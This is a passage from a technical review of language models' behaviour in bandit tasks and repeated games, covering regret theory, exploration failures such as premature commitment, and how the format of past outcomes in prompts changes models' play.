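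The mathematical version replaces clicks with losses. Each option has a hidden true loss z, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The text records t observations ℓ₁, …, ℓₜ of it, each with normal noise of the same size, and then names the option whose true loss is lowest. Given the record, z has mean Σᵢ ℓᵢ/(t + 1) and standard deviation σ/√(t + 1). Multiplying everything by t + 1 doesn't change which option is lowest, so the model names option a with

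P(a) = the probability that a has the lowest value of Σᵢ ℓᵢ(a) + σ√(t + 1) · ε(a)

where ε(a) is a fresh standard normal draw for each option. This is follow-the-perturbed-leader. Economists use the same kind of rule, called *quantal response*, to model people who usually but not always pick the better option.

Suppose σ is 1 and one of two options loses 0.2 less per round on average. The rule picks the better option with probability 0.75 after 24 rounds and 0.998 after 399 rounds. Its choices are close to random only while the difference in total loss is small compared with the noise, because a steady difference grows like t and the noise grows like √t. For d options with losses between −1 and 1, Park and colleagues prove that the rule's regret after T rounds is at most 4(σ + 1/σ)√(T log d). This bound also holds for adversarial losses, even though the hidden preferences in the training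 text never change.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The text must have this form, the named option must be the best one, and the model must reproduce the distribution of the text exactly. Park and colleagues show that the hidden losses needn't follow a normal distribution, and that the proof still holds when unrelated text is included, as long as the assumptions hold for text that follows a request for a decision. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data, so outsiders can't check whether it fits these assumptions.

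Park and colleagues tested the theory indirectly. They estimated the size of the noise from some of GPT-4's choices and used that estimate to predict its regret in other runs. The predictions were good where GPT-4 had low regret but poor on the two sequences where it failed. They conclude that GPT-4 can imitate the rule but may not always do so. This conclusion is hard to refute because any failure can be counted as a case where GPT-4 wasn't using the rule.

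Shuffling the past rounds would be a sharper test. The rule depends only on totals, so the same losses in a different order should give the same probabilities. GPT-4's success on the plain alternating sequence already counts against the theory. In that sequence, the action with the lower total loss is always the one about to lose 10. A player following the rule would favour that action, but GPT-4 used the order of the losses to avoid it. The theory therefore describes neither GPT-4's most impressive result nor its failures well. It remains a plausible account of the ordinary cases in between, though other rules that average the past and add some randomness could produce similar regret.

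### Games with the payoff table shown

Akata and colleagues studied GPT-4 at about the same time and reached a less favourable conclusion. They used the same six families of two-player games, 144 games in all, but put the whole payoff table in the prompt. Five models (GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models) played ten rounds against each other and themselves at temperature 0, answering with a single letter.

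The measure is a model's points divided by the most it could have earned if both players had acted to maximise that model's points. GPT-4 scored highest overall, at 0.854. It scored 0.992 in win-win games, 0.871 in the prisoner's dilemma family, 0.798 in biased games and 0.763 in second-best games.

Two games against simple programmed opponents show the behaviour behind these averages. In the prisoner's dilemma, one opponent defects in the first round and cooperates in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in every later round. It did much the same when Akata and colleagues changed the labels, the order of the options or the length of the game. When told the opponent's plan in advance, GPT-4 defected from the start. It cooperated again only when told that the other player might make mistakes.

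GPT-4 played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes with a partner that alternated between football and ballet, as people often do. It chose football, its own favourite, every time and so failed to match its partner in five rounds. Yet when asked to predict the partner's next move, it was right from round 5 on, and as an onlooker it was right from round 3 on. When the prompt asked for a prediction before each choice, GPT-4 began to alternate in round 5.

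Akata and colleagues also tested this predict-first prompt with 195 human participants. The prompt improved coordination and raised the participants' scores in the Battle of the Sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, it slightly increased joint cooperation but left scores about the same.

### Low regret and poor coordination together

Akata and colleagues don't report regret, but it can be calculated from their scores. The table shows GPT-4's results over ten rounds.

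| Game and opponent | GPT-4's points | Best single action in hindsight | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, always cooperates | 80 | Defect, 100 | 20 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, another GPT-4 | 80 | Defect, 100 | 20 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, defects once | 90 | Defect, 95 | 5 |
| Battle of the Sexes, always ballet | 42 | Ballet, 70 | 28 |
| Battle of the Sexes, alternates | 50 | Football, 50 | 0 |
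| The same, with the predict-first prompt | 71 | Football, 50 | −21 |

GPT-4 has zero external regret when it fails to alternate, because always choosing football, as it does, is the best single action against a partner who alternates. Its swap regret is also zero. The loss appears only when the benchmark can change from round to round. Matching the partner every time would have earned 85 points, so GPT-4's dynamic regret is 35. A model can therefore pass all of Park and colleagues' tests in a coordination game and still fail to alternate in the way Akata and colleagues describe.

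GPT-4's refusal to forgive looks even better when measured by regret. Its only regret against the opponent who defects once comes from cooperating in the first round. Its regret is four times as high against an opponent who always cooperates, because it cooperates throughout and gives up 2 points per round. This programmed opponent would never have punished a defection, so GPT-4 could have earned those points by defecting. The regret figure is misleading when the opponent is another GPT-4, because that opponent would have retaliated, as tit-for-tat does.

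GPT-4 did behave differently in two versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In Akata and colleagues' version, two copies of GPT-4 cooperated for all ten rounds. Against a cooperator, this produces the most regret the game allows, and that regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. In Park and colleagues' version, GPT-4's regret was sublinear. The most likely reason is the information in the prompt. If the prompt includes the full payoff table, a model can calculate that mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than mutual defection, and it may identify the game. If the prompt includes only the payoffs of the model's own actions, it provides no reason to do anything except move towards the action with the higher number. This explanation is untested, because the experiments also differ in their payoffs and in the form of the answer, and neither team varied only whether the table was shown.

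### Newer models

The closest recent counterpart to Park and colleagues' experiments is a prediction task in *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026). In each round, four experts each make a yes-or-no prediction, the model makes its own, and the program reveals the answer. Regret is how many more mistakes the model makes than the best expert.

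With the full history in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3 had about the same regret as a player who follows the majority or copies whichever expert was right last time. It seemed to rely on the last few rounds rather than each expert's overall record. Its regret fell considerably when it could write itself a short note after each round. The notes counted how often each expert had been right, the same information Hedge uses. Even so, Anand and colleagues report that both DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller Qwen-3-14B fell short of a Hedge-style algorithm. The improvement with notes suggests that even a newer model with all the information it needs may not add it up unless it can write down running totals.

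*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tests GPT models in repeated games against simulated opponents and measures *one-step regret*, which is how far an action's expected payoff falls short of the best reply's in that round. The researchers calculate this from the simulator's known probability for each next move, so the result does not depend on luck in the opponent's actual move. The measure would also detect GPT-4's failure to alternate, which external regret does not, but it excludes any effect of the action on later rounds.

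Most other recent work on games reports scores or cooperation rates. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4%. In a prisoner's dilemma with the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, such rates limit how high or low regret can be, because defecting earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. Claude Opus 4.6's external regret would be between about 0.7 and 1.4 per round, and GPT-5 Nano's at most 0.03. GPT-5 Nano does far better by this measure, even though mutual cooperation gives both players more than mutual defection.

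Not all language models seem to play as unforgivingly as GPT-4. In one of Affonso's examples, Claude Opus 4.6 keeps cooperating after its opponent has defected twice in a row. Some older models were cooperative too. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts GPT-4 with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, which cooperated at least as much as a typical person over 100 rounds in a study by Fontana and colleagues. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models played the prisoner's dilemma against 240 classical strategies, did at least as well as the best of them, and adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy.

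Newer models also treat the end of the game differently. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 didn't change its play in the last round. In Affonso's tests, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time up to round 9 and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. By defecting in round 10, Gemini avoids regret in the only round where the other player has no later chance to respond.

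*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that in games where future rounds matter, a player who only picks the best reply to the opponent's predicted next move will generally fail to sustain this kind of cooperation, because that reply is to defect. A player who infers the opponent's whole strategy and compares plans for the rest of the game should eventually reach a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The paper compares both approaches with an unassisted model, using Qwen 3.5-27B in five games.

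None of these newer experiments uses Park and colleagues' disguised alternation or their adversary that punishes whichever action the model is more likely to choose. GPT-4's failures on those two sequences therefore apply only to models from 2023 and 2024, and whether current models would also fail is an open question.

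## Exploration when only the chosen option's outcome is seen

Under bandit feedback, a player that overrates a button keeps pressing it and lowers its estimate after disappointing results, but a player that underrates a button stops pressing it and gets no new results that could raise the estimate. Under full-information feedback, the player can correct both errors because it sees the outcome of every button.

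This happens easily with the greedy algorithm. In the harder five-button task of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the best button gives a reward with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.4. The best button gives no reward on its first press with probability 0.4, and at least one of the others gives a reward on its first press with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87. Both happen in about 35% of runs, and greedy then never returns to the best button. A later streak of unrewarded presses can have the same effect. In 48% of 1,000 simulated runs of 100 rounds, greedy never pressed the best button in the second half. Expected regret in such a run grows by 0.2 per round until the run ends.

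### Thirty-two prompts for one task

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether language models make the same mistake, and several later studies reuse their task and their statistics. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B, all released in 2023. Their prompts combined five choices, which gives 2⁵ = 32 designs:

- a story about buttons or about advertisements
- a hint about strategy, or no hint
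- a list of past rounds, or a table with each option's count and average
- an answer that names one option, or one that gives a probability for each
- an immediate answer, or written reasoning first

The buttons version gives only a slight hint, telling the model that it is "a bandit algorithm". Only the advertisement version mentions the need to explore.

GPT-3.5 played every combination of prompt and temperature 20 times. GPT-4 cost about ten times as much to run, so it played only ten representative combinations, ten times each. Most runs lasted 100 rounds, but a few GPT-4 prompts were run for 200 and one for 500.

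Because total reward is so noisy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues relied on three other statistics. K is the number of options, T is the number of rounds, and nₐ(t) is the number of times the player has chosen option a by round t.

SuffFailFreq(t) = the share of runs in which the player never chooses the best option in rounds t to T

MinFrac(t) = the average, over runs, of minₐ nₐ(t) ÷ t

GreedyFrac = the average, over runs, of (rounds with a greedy choice) ÷ T

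Krishnamurthy and colleagues usually calculate the suffix failure frequency at T/2, where it is the share of runs in which the player never chooses the best option in the second half. MinFrac is the share of rounds that went to the least-used option. Multiplied by K, it ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the player used all options equally. It should fall as the player learns which options are bad. If it stays high, they call this a *uniform-like failure*. A player that presses the five buttons equally often has an expected regret of 0.16 per round, nearly as much as one that is stuck on a worse button.

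The table gives some of the results for the hard task over 100 rounds. Reward is scaled so that always pressing a worse button earns 0 on average and always pressing the best one earns 1.

| Player | Median reward | Suffix failures | K × MinFrac | GreedyFrac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 1.00 |
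| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4, table of averages | 0.60 | 60% | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4, answers with probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4, hint, averages and repeated request to reason | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The basic prompt uses buttons, no hint, a plain list and an immediate answer at temperature 0. Judged by reward alone, GPT-4 with this prompt beats UCB, although it stopped pressing the best button in half of its runs. In some runs it presses the best button nearly every time, and in others hardly at all. A player that settles on one button immediately, and picks the right one in half of its runs, has an average reward of 0.5 on this scale from the start. UCB spends many of its first 100 rounds on worse buttons, so it is barely ahead of this player by round 100. By round 200, UCB's median is 0.70, while this player still averages 0.5.

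Taking the median makes this worse, because when runs split into two groups, the median falls in the larger group, even if that group is only slightly larger. Ten runs are also very few for such a noisy measure.

The loss became clear when the basic prompt was run for 500 rounds. GPT-4 had suffix failures in more than 60% of its 20 runs and earned much less than UCB and Thompson sampling. Lower regret doesn't guarantee fewer suffix failures. *When Greedy Wins* (2025), a study of models trained on bandit tasks, reports that the trained models had lower regret than the original model but abandoned the best option more often.

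GPT-4 lost the best button about as often as the greedy algorithm does, but with the basic prompt only 52% of its choices were greedy. It often chose a button that was neither the best nor the one with the highest average so far. When the prompt listed the averages, so that GPT-4 didn't have to calculate them, 99% of its choices were greedy, and it still lost the best button in six runs out of ten.

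### The prompt that worked

Only one of GPT-4's ten combinations avoided both kinds of failure. It used the buttons story with the hint, the table of averages, temperature 0, and a request to think step by step both in the instructions and at the end of the prompt. Krishnamurthy and colleagues repeated it with 40 new runs of 200 rounds, which guards against the first result having been luck. The suffix failure rate was 3%. With a plain list instead of the averages and everything else the same, it was 12%.

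GPT-4 explored successfully with this combination, but its median reward over those 200 rounds was 0.54, lower than Thompson sampling (0.59), the version with the plain list (0.65) and UCB (0.70). It kept switching buttons, as Thompson sampling does, and should earn more than the version with the plain list in a long enough run. Krishnamurthy and colleagues didn't test a longer run, and their advertisement results don't include this combination.

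The older models did worse. GPT-3.5 had suffix failures in 85% of runs with several prompts, and Llama 2 had them in at least half of its runs with every prompt. GPT-3.5 could avoid them at temperature 1, but with some of those prompts it then pressed each button about equally often.

Other prompt changes also helped. Park and colleagues later ran the same hard task for 100 rounds, and both GPT-4 and GPT-4o explored well when the prompt asked for reasoning and probabilities and included preprocessed data on past losses. Without the preprocessing, both models failed again. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models often committed early to a worse option when the prompt only stated the goal. It also tested a prompt that directly told them to explore.

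### Greediness and copying in Gemma 2

Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed that models stop exploring but said less about why. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes in the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

*Action coverage* is the share of options that a model has tried at least once. Each model played 64 bandits for 50 rounds each, and the options were buttons. With ten buttons and written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of them, and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried no more than 45%. Coverage hardly grew after the tenth round, because the models kept choosing the best of the few buttons they had tried.

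Schmied and colleagues call this failure to try every button *greediness*, but the models explore less than the greedy algorithm, which tries each button once. If the best of ten buttons is equally likely to be any of them, a model that tries 65% of the buttons misses the best one in about a third of its runs. Low coverage is easier to defend with 20 buttons, where trying them all would take 40% of the run, but it still hurt the models' performance, as their regret stayed well above UCB's.

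The other fault is *frequency bias*, a tendency to choose whichever action appears most often in the prompt. In an ordinary run, this is hard to tell apart from greediness because the most-pressed button usually also has the best average. To separate the two, Schmied and colleagues wrote the records themselves. Each record began with random presses and ended with up to 100 repetitions of one button. The repeated button was the best of the ten only 10% of the time. They then recorded the model's next choice.

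The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time and became more certain of it with each repetition. The 27-billion-parameter model largely stopped this copying. It chose the most frequent button only 14% of the time and became slightly less certain with more repetition. But it was still greedy, mostly choosing the button with the highest average.

A model that copies the most frequent choice in its record can neglect the other buttons permanently, even if no payoff was misleading. Each press adds that button's name to the record again, which makes the model more likely to press it next time, even if its rewards are low. A greedy player would switch once another button had a higher average reward. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this frequency bias comes from training on text prediction, because models trained to imitate recorded behaviour show a similar bias.

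*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports an extreme case of early commitment in Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. It played a 500-round bandit based on Krishnamurthy and colleagues' task. Judging from the regret figures, the gap between the best option and the rest was 0.2, as in that task.

| Player over 500 rounds | Suffix failures | Best option chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
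| UCB | 1% | 82% | 17.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 74% | 25.7 |
| Greedy | 47% | 52% | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, temperature 0 | 90% | 10% | 90.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, temperature 1 | 85% | 13% | 86.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, temperature 1.5 | 0% | 68% | 34.6 |

The model played 20 runs at each temperature. At temperature 0, its results exactly match those of pressing one button throughout each 500-round run, with that button being the right one in two runs. At temperature 1.5, random variation in its replies made it try other buttons, and it did better than greedy. Gurjar and colleagues also observed more invalid replies at high temperatures, so raising the temperature is a crude remedy.

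### Why easy tasks flatter a model

Many later experiments use fewer options and wider gaps than the five-button task. The figures below show how much this matters. The first column gives the chance that greedy, after trying each option once, never chooses the best one again. The second gives the number of presses per button needed for the expected difference between the best option's average and another's to reach twice its standard error, a rough threshold for telling them apart.

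| Task | Greedy shut out at the start | Presses of each needed |
|---|---|---|
| Five options, 0.6 against 0.4 | 34.8% | 48 |
| Four options, 0.75 against 0.25 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Two options, 0.65 against 0.30 | 10.5% | 15 |
| Two options, 0.75 against 0.25 | 6.3% | 6 |
| Any number of options, no noise | 0% | 1 |

The four-option task is the easy version from Krishnamurthy and colleagues. The greedy algorithm, which never explores, had the highest median scaled reward on it (0.92, against 0.88 for UCB and 0.84 for Thompson sampling), so a high score on this task can't show that a model explores. Greedy still stopped choosing the best option in 19% of runs. GPT-4 had no suffix failures with any of the buttons prompts tested, and 97% of its choices with the basic prompt were greedy. However, each prompt had only three runs, and in the advertisement version one of the three basic runs failed even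 on this easy task.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested newer models on the easiest noisy task in the table. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek chose between Planet X and Planet Y for 100 rounds, 200 times per condition, and had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't write out any reasoning. At temperature 0, they chose the better planet 95% to 98% of the time. But the better planet was always X, and the models nearly always chose X first, before they had any evidence, so their initial preference happened to favour the right answer.

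In another condition, both planets gave a reward with probability 0.25. Regret is zero there whatever the player chooses, so the condition can show a player's habits separately from their effect on regret. At temperature 0, between 90% and 97% of runs put at least 80 of the 100 choices on one planet, while people in an earlier study split their choices about evenly. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of their losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%, even though losses were frequent and a player couldn't know that the other planet was no better. Staying with one planet in this way leads to suffix failures in a harder task.

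Wang and colleagues also tried a temperature of 2, and Gemini's rate of choosing the better planet fell to 65%. They attribute the drop to invalid replies, but only about 2% of replies were invalid. Gemini also switched planets after 32% of its wins, which explains the drop better.

*TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) is often hard to interpret for a similar reason. The benchmark describes each result in words ("You earned a token") and gives no numbers. The main version has two slot machines that pay 30% and 65% of the time, and each of the 500 runs lasts 25 rounds. Lim and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B chose the better machine 89.2% of the time, compared with 51.1% for Thompson sampling, 37.5% for the larger Qwen3-8B, 31.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 25.4% for Phi-2. They conclude that Qwen3-8B was overthinking.

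These figures have several problems. A random player should choose the better of two machines half the time, but the reported figure is 31.8%, about what one would expect from averaging over versions with two, three, four and five machines. Qwen3-4B's reported reward is 11,150 tokens in 12,500 rounds, but a machine that pays 65% of the time would yield only about 8,125. For all four language models, the reward equals the number of times they chose the best machine, so it evidently isn't a count of tokens. The 65% machine is also always number 2, so a model biased toward answering "2" would score well without learning anything. Lim and colleagues' ranking is therefore weak evidence about exploration, and even weaker evidence that small models explore better than large ones or the reverse.

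### Bandit tests of reasoning models

Some of the early failures happened because models could not tell from past results which option was best. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, removed exploration from the five-button task by giving a model a complete list of results for every button and asking only which button had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong, especially when the list was long or the top two averages were close. GPT-5 mini was right every time.

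This fits the 2024 finding that GPT-4 made the greedy choice 52% of the time with the basic prompt. A current reasoning model would presumably choose less erratically. But GPT-4 was about as skilled when it could read the averages from a table, and it still stopped choosing the best button in most runs. Harris and Slivkins therefore explain only part of the early failures, as they acknowledge, and their test can't show whether GPT-5 mini would press a button that currently looks second-best.

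Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, did test whole runs. They compared GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 with three reasoning models, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. To describe how each player explored, they fitted a formula from psychology to its choices:

P(choose option k) is proportional to exp(β[Qₖ + φSₖ + ρIₖ])

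Qₖ is the option's average payoff, estimated from the results so far. Sₖ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and Iₖ is 1 if the player chose the option in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A low β means choices are noisy, which is *random exploration*. A positive φ means the player favours options it knows little about, which is *directed exploration*. A positive ρ means the player tends to repeat its previous choice. UCB has a high φ because it adds a bonus to rarely tried options.

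In a task with two options and fixed average payoffs, more thinking generally raised φ and made choices less random. Over 300 rounds, the models with the most thinking had about as little regret as UCB. But the task is easy: the two averages typically differ by about 11 points, while the noise has a standard deviation of only about 3, so pressing each option once is usually enough to tell which is better.

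Zhang and colleagues also estimated how quickly each player's exploration declines. They assumed that a player adds random noise to each option's average before choosing, and that this noise is proportional to 1/(n + 1)^α after n tries of the option. Regret grows most slowly when α is 0.5. When α is 0, the noise never shrinks, and the result resembles a uniform-like failure. When α is above 0.5, the noise shrinks too fast, and the player risks suffix failures.

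GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an estimated α near 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an α of 0.288 without thinking and 0.391 with it. o3-mini's α was above 0.5, so this reasoning model tends to settle on an option too early, much as GPT-4 did. o3-mini's low regret in the two-option task is probably due in large part to the wide gap between the options.

Temperature did not significantly change the three older models' strategies, unlike in Gurjar and colleagues' runs with Llama. The two studies used different temperatures, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that random sampling will stop a model from neglecting an option.

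### People and models compared

In the two-option task, people explored much as the reasoning models did. Forty-five online participants and all the language models had low regret over ten rounds, and the differences in regret were about as large as the regret from one wrong choice.

Zhang and colleagues then used a task in which the average payoffs of four options drift over 300 rounds. An option that is poor in round 50 may be the best by round 200, so a player has to keep checking. The 31 human participants had the lowest dynamic regret of any group. More thinking reduced the models' regret considerably, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did better than the standard algorithms, which assume that payoffs are fixed. But the models still showed almost no directed exploration. Like UCB, they often committed to an option in the first 50 rounds or so and adjusted only after a lot of evidence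 that the payoffs had changed.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates gathering evidence from using it. The task has four buttons that light up red or green. One button is red 90% of the time, and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the one it thinks is biased. Unlike in a standard bandit task, only the final answer counts, so the player has no reason to avoid a button because of low rewards.

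The best possible player is right 67.8% of the time, and one that guesses is right 25% of the time. The 46 people who finished all their games averaged about 61%, level with GPT-5 mini, which was among the best models. Guiomar and colleagues divided each player's shortfall into two parts:

Sampling loss = the best player's success rate − the success rate of perfect reasoning from this player's evidence

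Inference loss = the success rate of perfect reasoning from this player's evidence − this player's actual success rate

Eight models played at both low and high reasoning effort. More reasoning cut their inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but their sampling loss by only 3.0. With more reasoning, several models drew conclusions from the evidence at least as well as people did. Every model gathered evidence worse than people did, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one of the conditions. The open model gpt-oss-20b wrote more when choosing what to press than when giving its final answer, so short deliberation doesn't seem to be the reason.

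In this task, the best way to gather evidence is to keep pressing the available button that is most likely to be the biased one. With little reasoning, GPT-5 instead chose buttons almost without regard to the evidence, which is a different fault from premature commitment. After 15 rounds, the button it chose had on average about a 25% probability of being the biased one, the same as for a random press. With extended reasoning, this rose to 61%. GPT-5's behaviour with little reasoning resembles GPT-4's uniform-like failures more than GPT-4's suffix failures.

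### More options and longer tasks

None of these experiments tests a current reasoning model on Krishnamurthy and colleagues' hard task for several hundred rounds, so it is unknown whether such a model would still abandon the best button in a large share of runs. Judging by their results, small models and larger models that must answer without reasoning probably still would.

Tests with more options suggest that models still don't always explore fully. Austin and colleagues compared versions of their bandit with three and five options. In the version without a story, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried nearly all of the three options, but on average no more than three of the five. When option names pointed to a bad choice, it tried an average of 2.67 of the five, and its normalised regret was 0.60, against 0.27 with three options. Regret didn't rise consistently with the number of options across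 other models and stories.

In open-ended tasks there may be too many possibilities to try each one even once. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance at discovering new combinations of elements, though o1 did better. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models had a limited number of queries to find the best solution in several interactive tasks. Simple programs that explore first and exploit afterwards beat the models on every task. When the task was to find the highest point of a hidden landscape, Qwen2.5-7B often found a minor peak early and spent most of its remaining queries close to it.

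Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a stronger and more recent model, has shown similar behaviour. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed attempts by the model at long interactive tasks and found limited exploration in 38 of them, where it settled on a mediocre strategy without testing alternatives systematically. Because the count covers only failures, it doesn't show how often Gemini stops exploring too soon overall. In 27 of the 47 attempts, Gemini had found relevant information earlier but failed to retrieve it or give it enough weight.

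## How past outcomes are presented to the model

Two experiments from 2024 seem to conflict on how best to present past rounds in a prompt. In the five-button task of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, GPT-4 explored reliably with only one prompt, which gave each button's number of presses and average reward instead of a list of rounds. But when Park and colleagues replaced a list of losses with each action's total loss, GPT-4's regret rose sharply.

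Park and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the 500-round sequence in which a loss of 10 first alternates between two actions and then falls on action 1 in every round. GPT-4's regret was negative when it received the full list of past losses, but when it received the totals, its regret was much higher than that of follow-the-regularised-leader and follow-the-perturbed-leader. The p-value for the difference was 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵⁷.

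### What a summary keeps and what it loses

Six rounds are enough to show the problem. In both of these sequences, each action loses 10 three times.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating: action 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Alternating: action 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| In blocks: action 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| In blocks: action 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

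A reader of the first list will expect action 1 to lose next, and a reader of the second will probably expect action 2 to lose next. The totals are 30 and 30 for both lists, and would be the same for 18 other orders. When the losses alternate, the totals are misleading after an odd number of rounds. After round 5, for example, they are 30 and 20, so action 2 looks better just before it loses 10.

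Suppose the alternation lasts for 100 rounds. A player who always picks the option with the lower total, and splits its probability evenly when the totals tie, finishes the 500 rounds with a regret of 255, while a player who knew the whole pattern would have a regret of −500.

In a bandit with fixed rates, the order of the results doesn't matter. If a button pays with probability μ, the probability of any particular record with s rewards in n presses is

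μˢ(1 − μ)ⁿ⁻ˢ

whatever order the rewards came in. The count and the average together give s and n, so they contain everything the record can reveal about μ. Statisticians call such a summary *sufficient*. It costs the model no useful information and spares it the arithmetic. The two experiments are therefore compatible, because totals or averages are harmless only when the order of the rounds carries no information. The count matters too. An average of 0.6 is much weaker evidence after 5 presses than after 50, and UCB's exploration bonus depends on that difference.

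Lost information may be only part of the explanation. Park and colleagues also used totals in 500-round runs with random losses, where the order of the losses is irrelevant, and GPT-4o's regret still grew faster than that of the two algorithms. They didn't test random losses with a full list over 500 rounds, so either the totals or the longer run could be responsible.

A program can also add estimates of payoffs that the player never saw. This preprocessing helped GPT-4 and GPT-4o in Park and colleagues' runs of the five-button task. In the standard version, the program divides the chosen option's loss by the probability with which the player chose it, and enters 0 for the other options. A loss of 1 on an option chosen with probability 0.2 becomes 5. The estimate is correct on average, since 0.2 × 5 = 1, and it stops rarely chosen options from looking better just because they have fewer recorded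 losses. With this preprocessing, GPT-4o's suffix failures fell from 20% of runs to none, and GPT-4 spread its choices less evenly, about as Thompson sampling does. Median rewards over the 100 rounds hardly changed.

Averages are still used with newer models. Austin and colleagues adapted the successful 2024 prompt for their 2026 bandit tasks and gave the model each option's observed mean.

### Eight versions of a driver's history

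Goodyear and colleagues systematically varied the history shown to the model in a game with a known equilibrium. In each of 40 rounds, 18 simulated drivers, all GPT-4o, each start with 400 points, choose a route and pay its cost.

The first network has two routes, each costing 210 points plus 10 for every driver on it. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route, and each driver pays 300 points and keeps 100.

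The second network adds a free bridge between the two routes. A driver who crosses it replaces a fixed cost of 210 with a congestion charge of at most 180, so the bridge is always each driver's best choice. When all 18 drivers take it, each pays 360 and keeps 40. This is *Braess's paradox*, in which an extra road makes everyone worse off.

The eight histories combine three two-way choices. The prompt shows the driver's own past routes, either alone or with the number of drivers who took each route. It gives either the driver's payoff or its regret, which is how much higher the payoff from the best route would have been in that round. Dynamic regret is the sum of these regrets over a run. The history is either a chat transcript, which includes the model's earlier replies, or a round-by-round list of results. Goodyear and colleagues call the list a "summary", but it keeps every round in order,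 so it is closer to Park and colleagues' full history than to their totals.

In the two-route network, the versions differ less in information than they seem to. The prompt gives the cost formulas and the number of drivers, so a driver can work out everything else from its own payoff. For example, a driver left with 60 points had a cost of 340, so 13 drivers must have used its route and 5 the other. Switching would have left it with 130 points, so its regret is 70. A driver can work out just as much from a regret above zero, but a regret of zero shows only that at most nine drivers used its route. Large differences in play on this network therefore come mostly from how the outcomes are presented.

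| History | Routes shown | Feedback | Two routes: variation around the average | Three routes: drivers on the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Everyone's | Payoff | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Transcript | Own | Payoff | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| Transcript | Everyone's | Regret | 6.7 | 9.9 |
| Transcript | Own | Regret | 8.0 | 17.5 |
| List | Everyone's | Payoff | 3.5 | 10.9 |
| List | Own | Payoff | 2.3 | 15.9 |
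| List | Everyone's | Regret | 2.9 | 17.4 |
| List | Own | Regret | 2.1 | 17.7 |
| Equilibrium | | | 0 | 18 |

The table gives variation for the two-route network because the averages are misleading. They are close to nine drivers per route in most versions, even though drivers swung back and forth between the routes when the history was a transcript. Goodyear and colleagues label the variation as standard errors, but the figures are so large that they must reflect differences between rounds. With transcripts, the emptier route had on average about 15% of the drivers, compared with 40% with lists and 50% in equilibrium. Regret was four to five times lower with lists than with transcripts.

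In one sample prompt, the drivers swing between two routes. Thirteen take one route in round 1, 17 take the other in round 2, and 14 take the first again in round 3. They all use the same model and see the same congestion, so they tend to leave the crowded route together.

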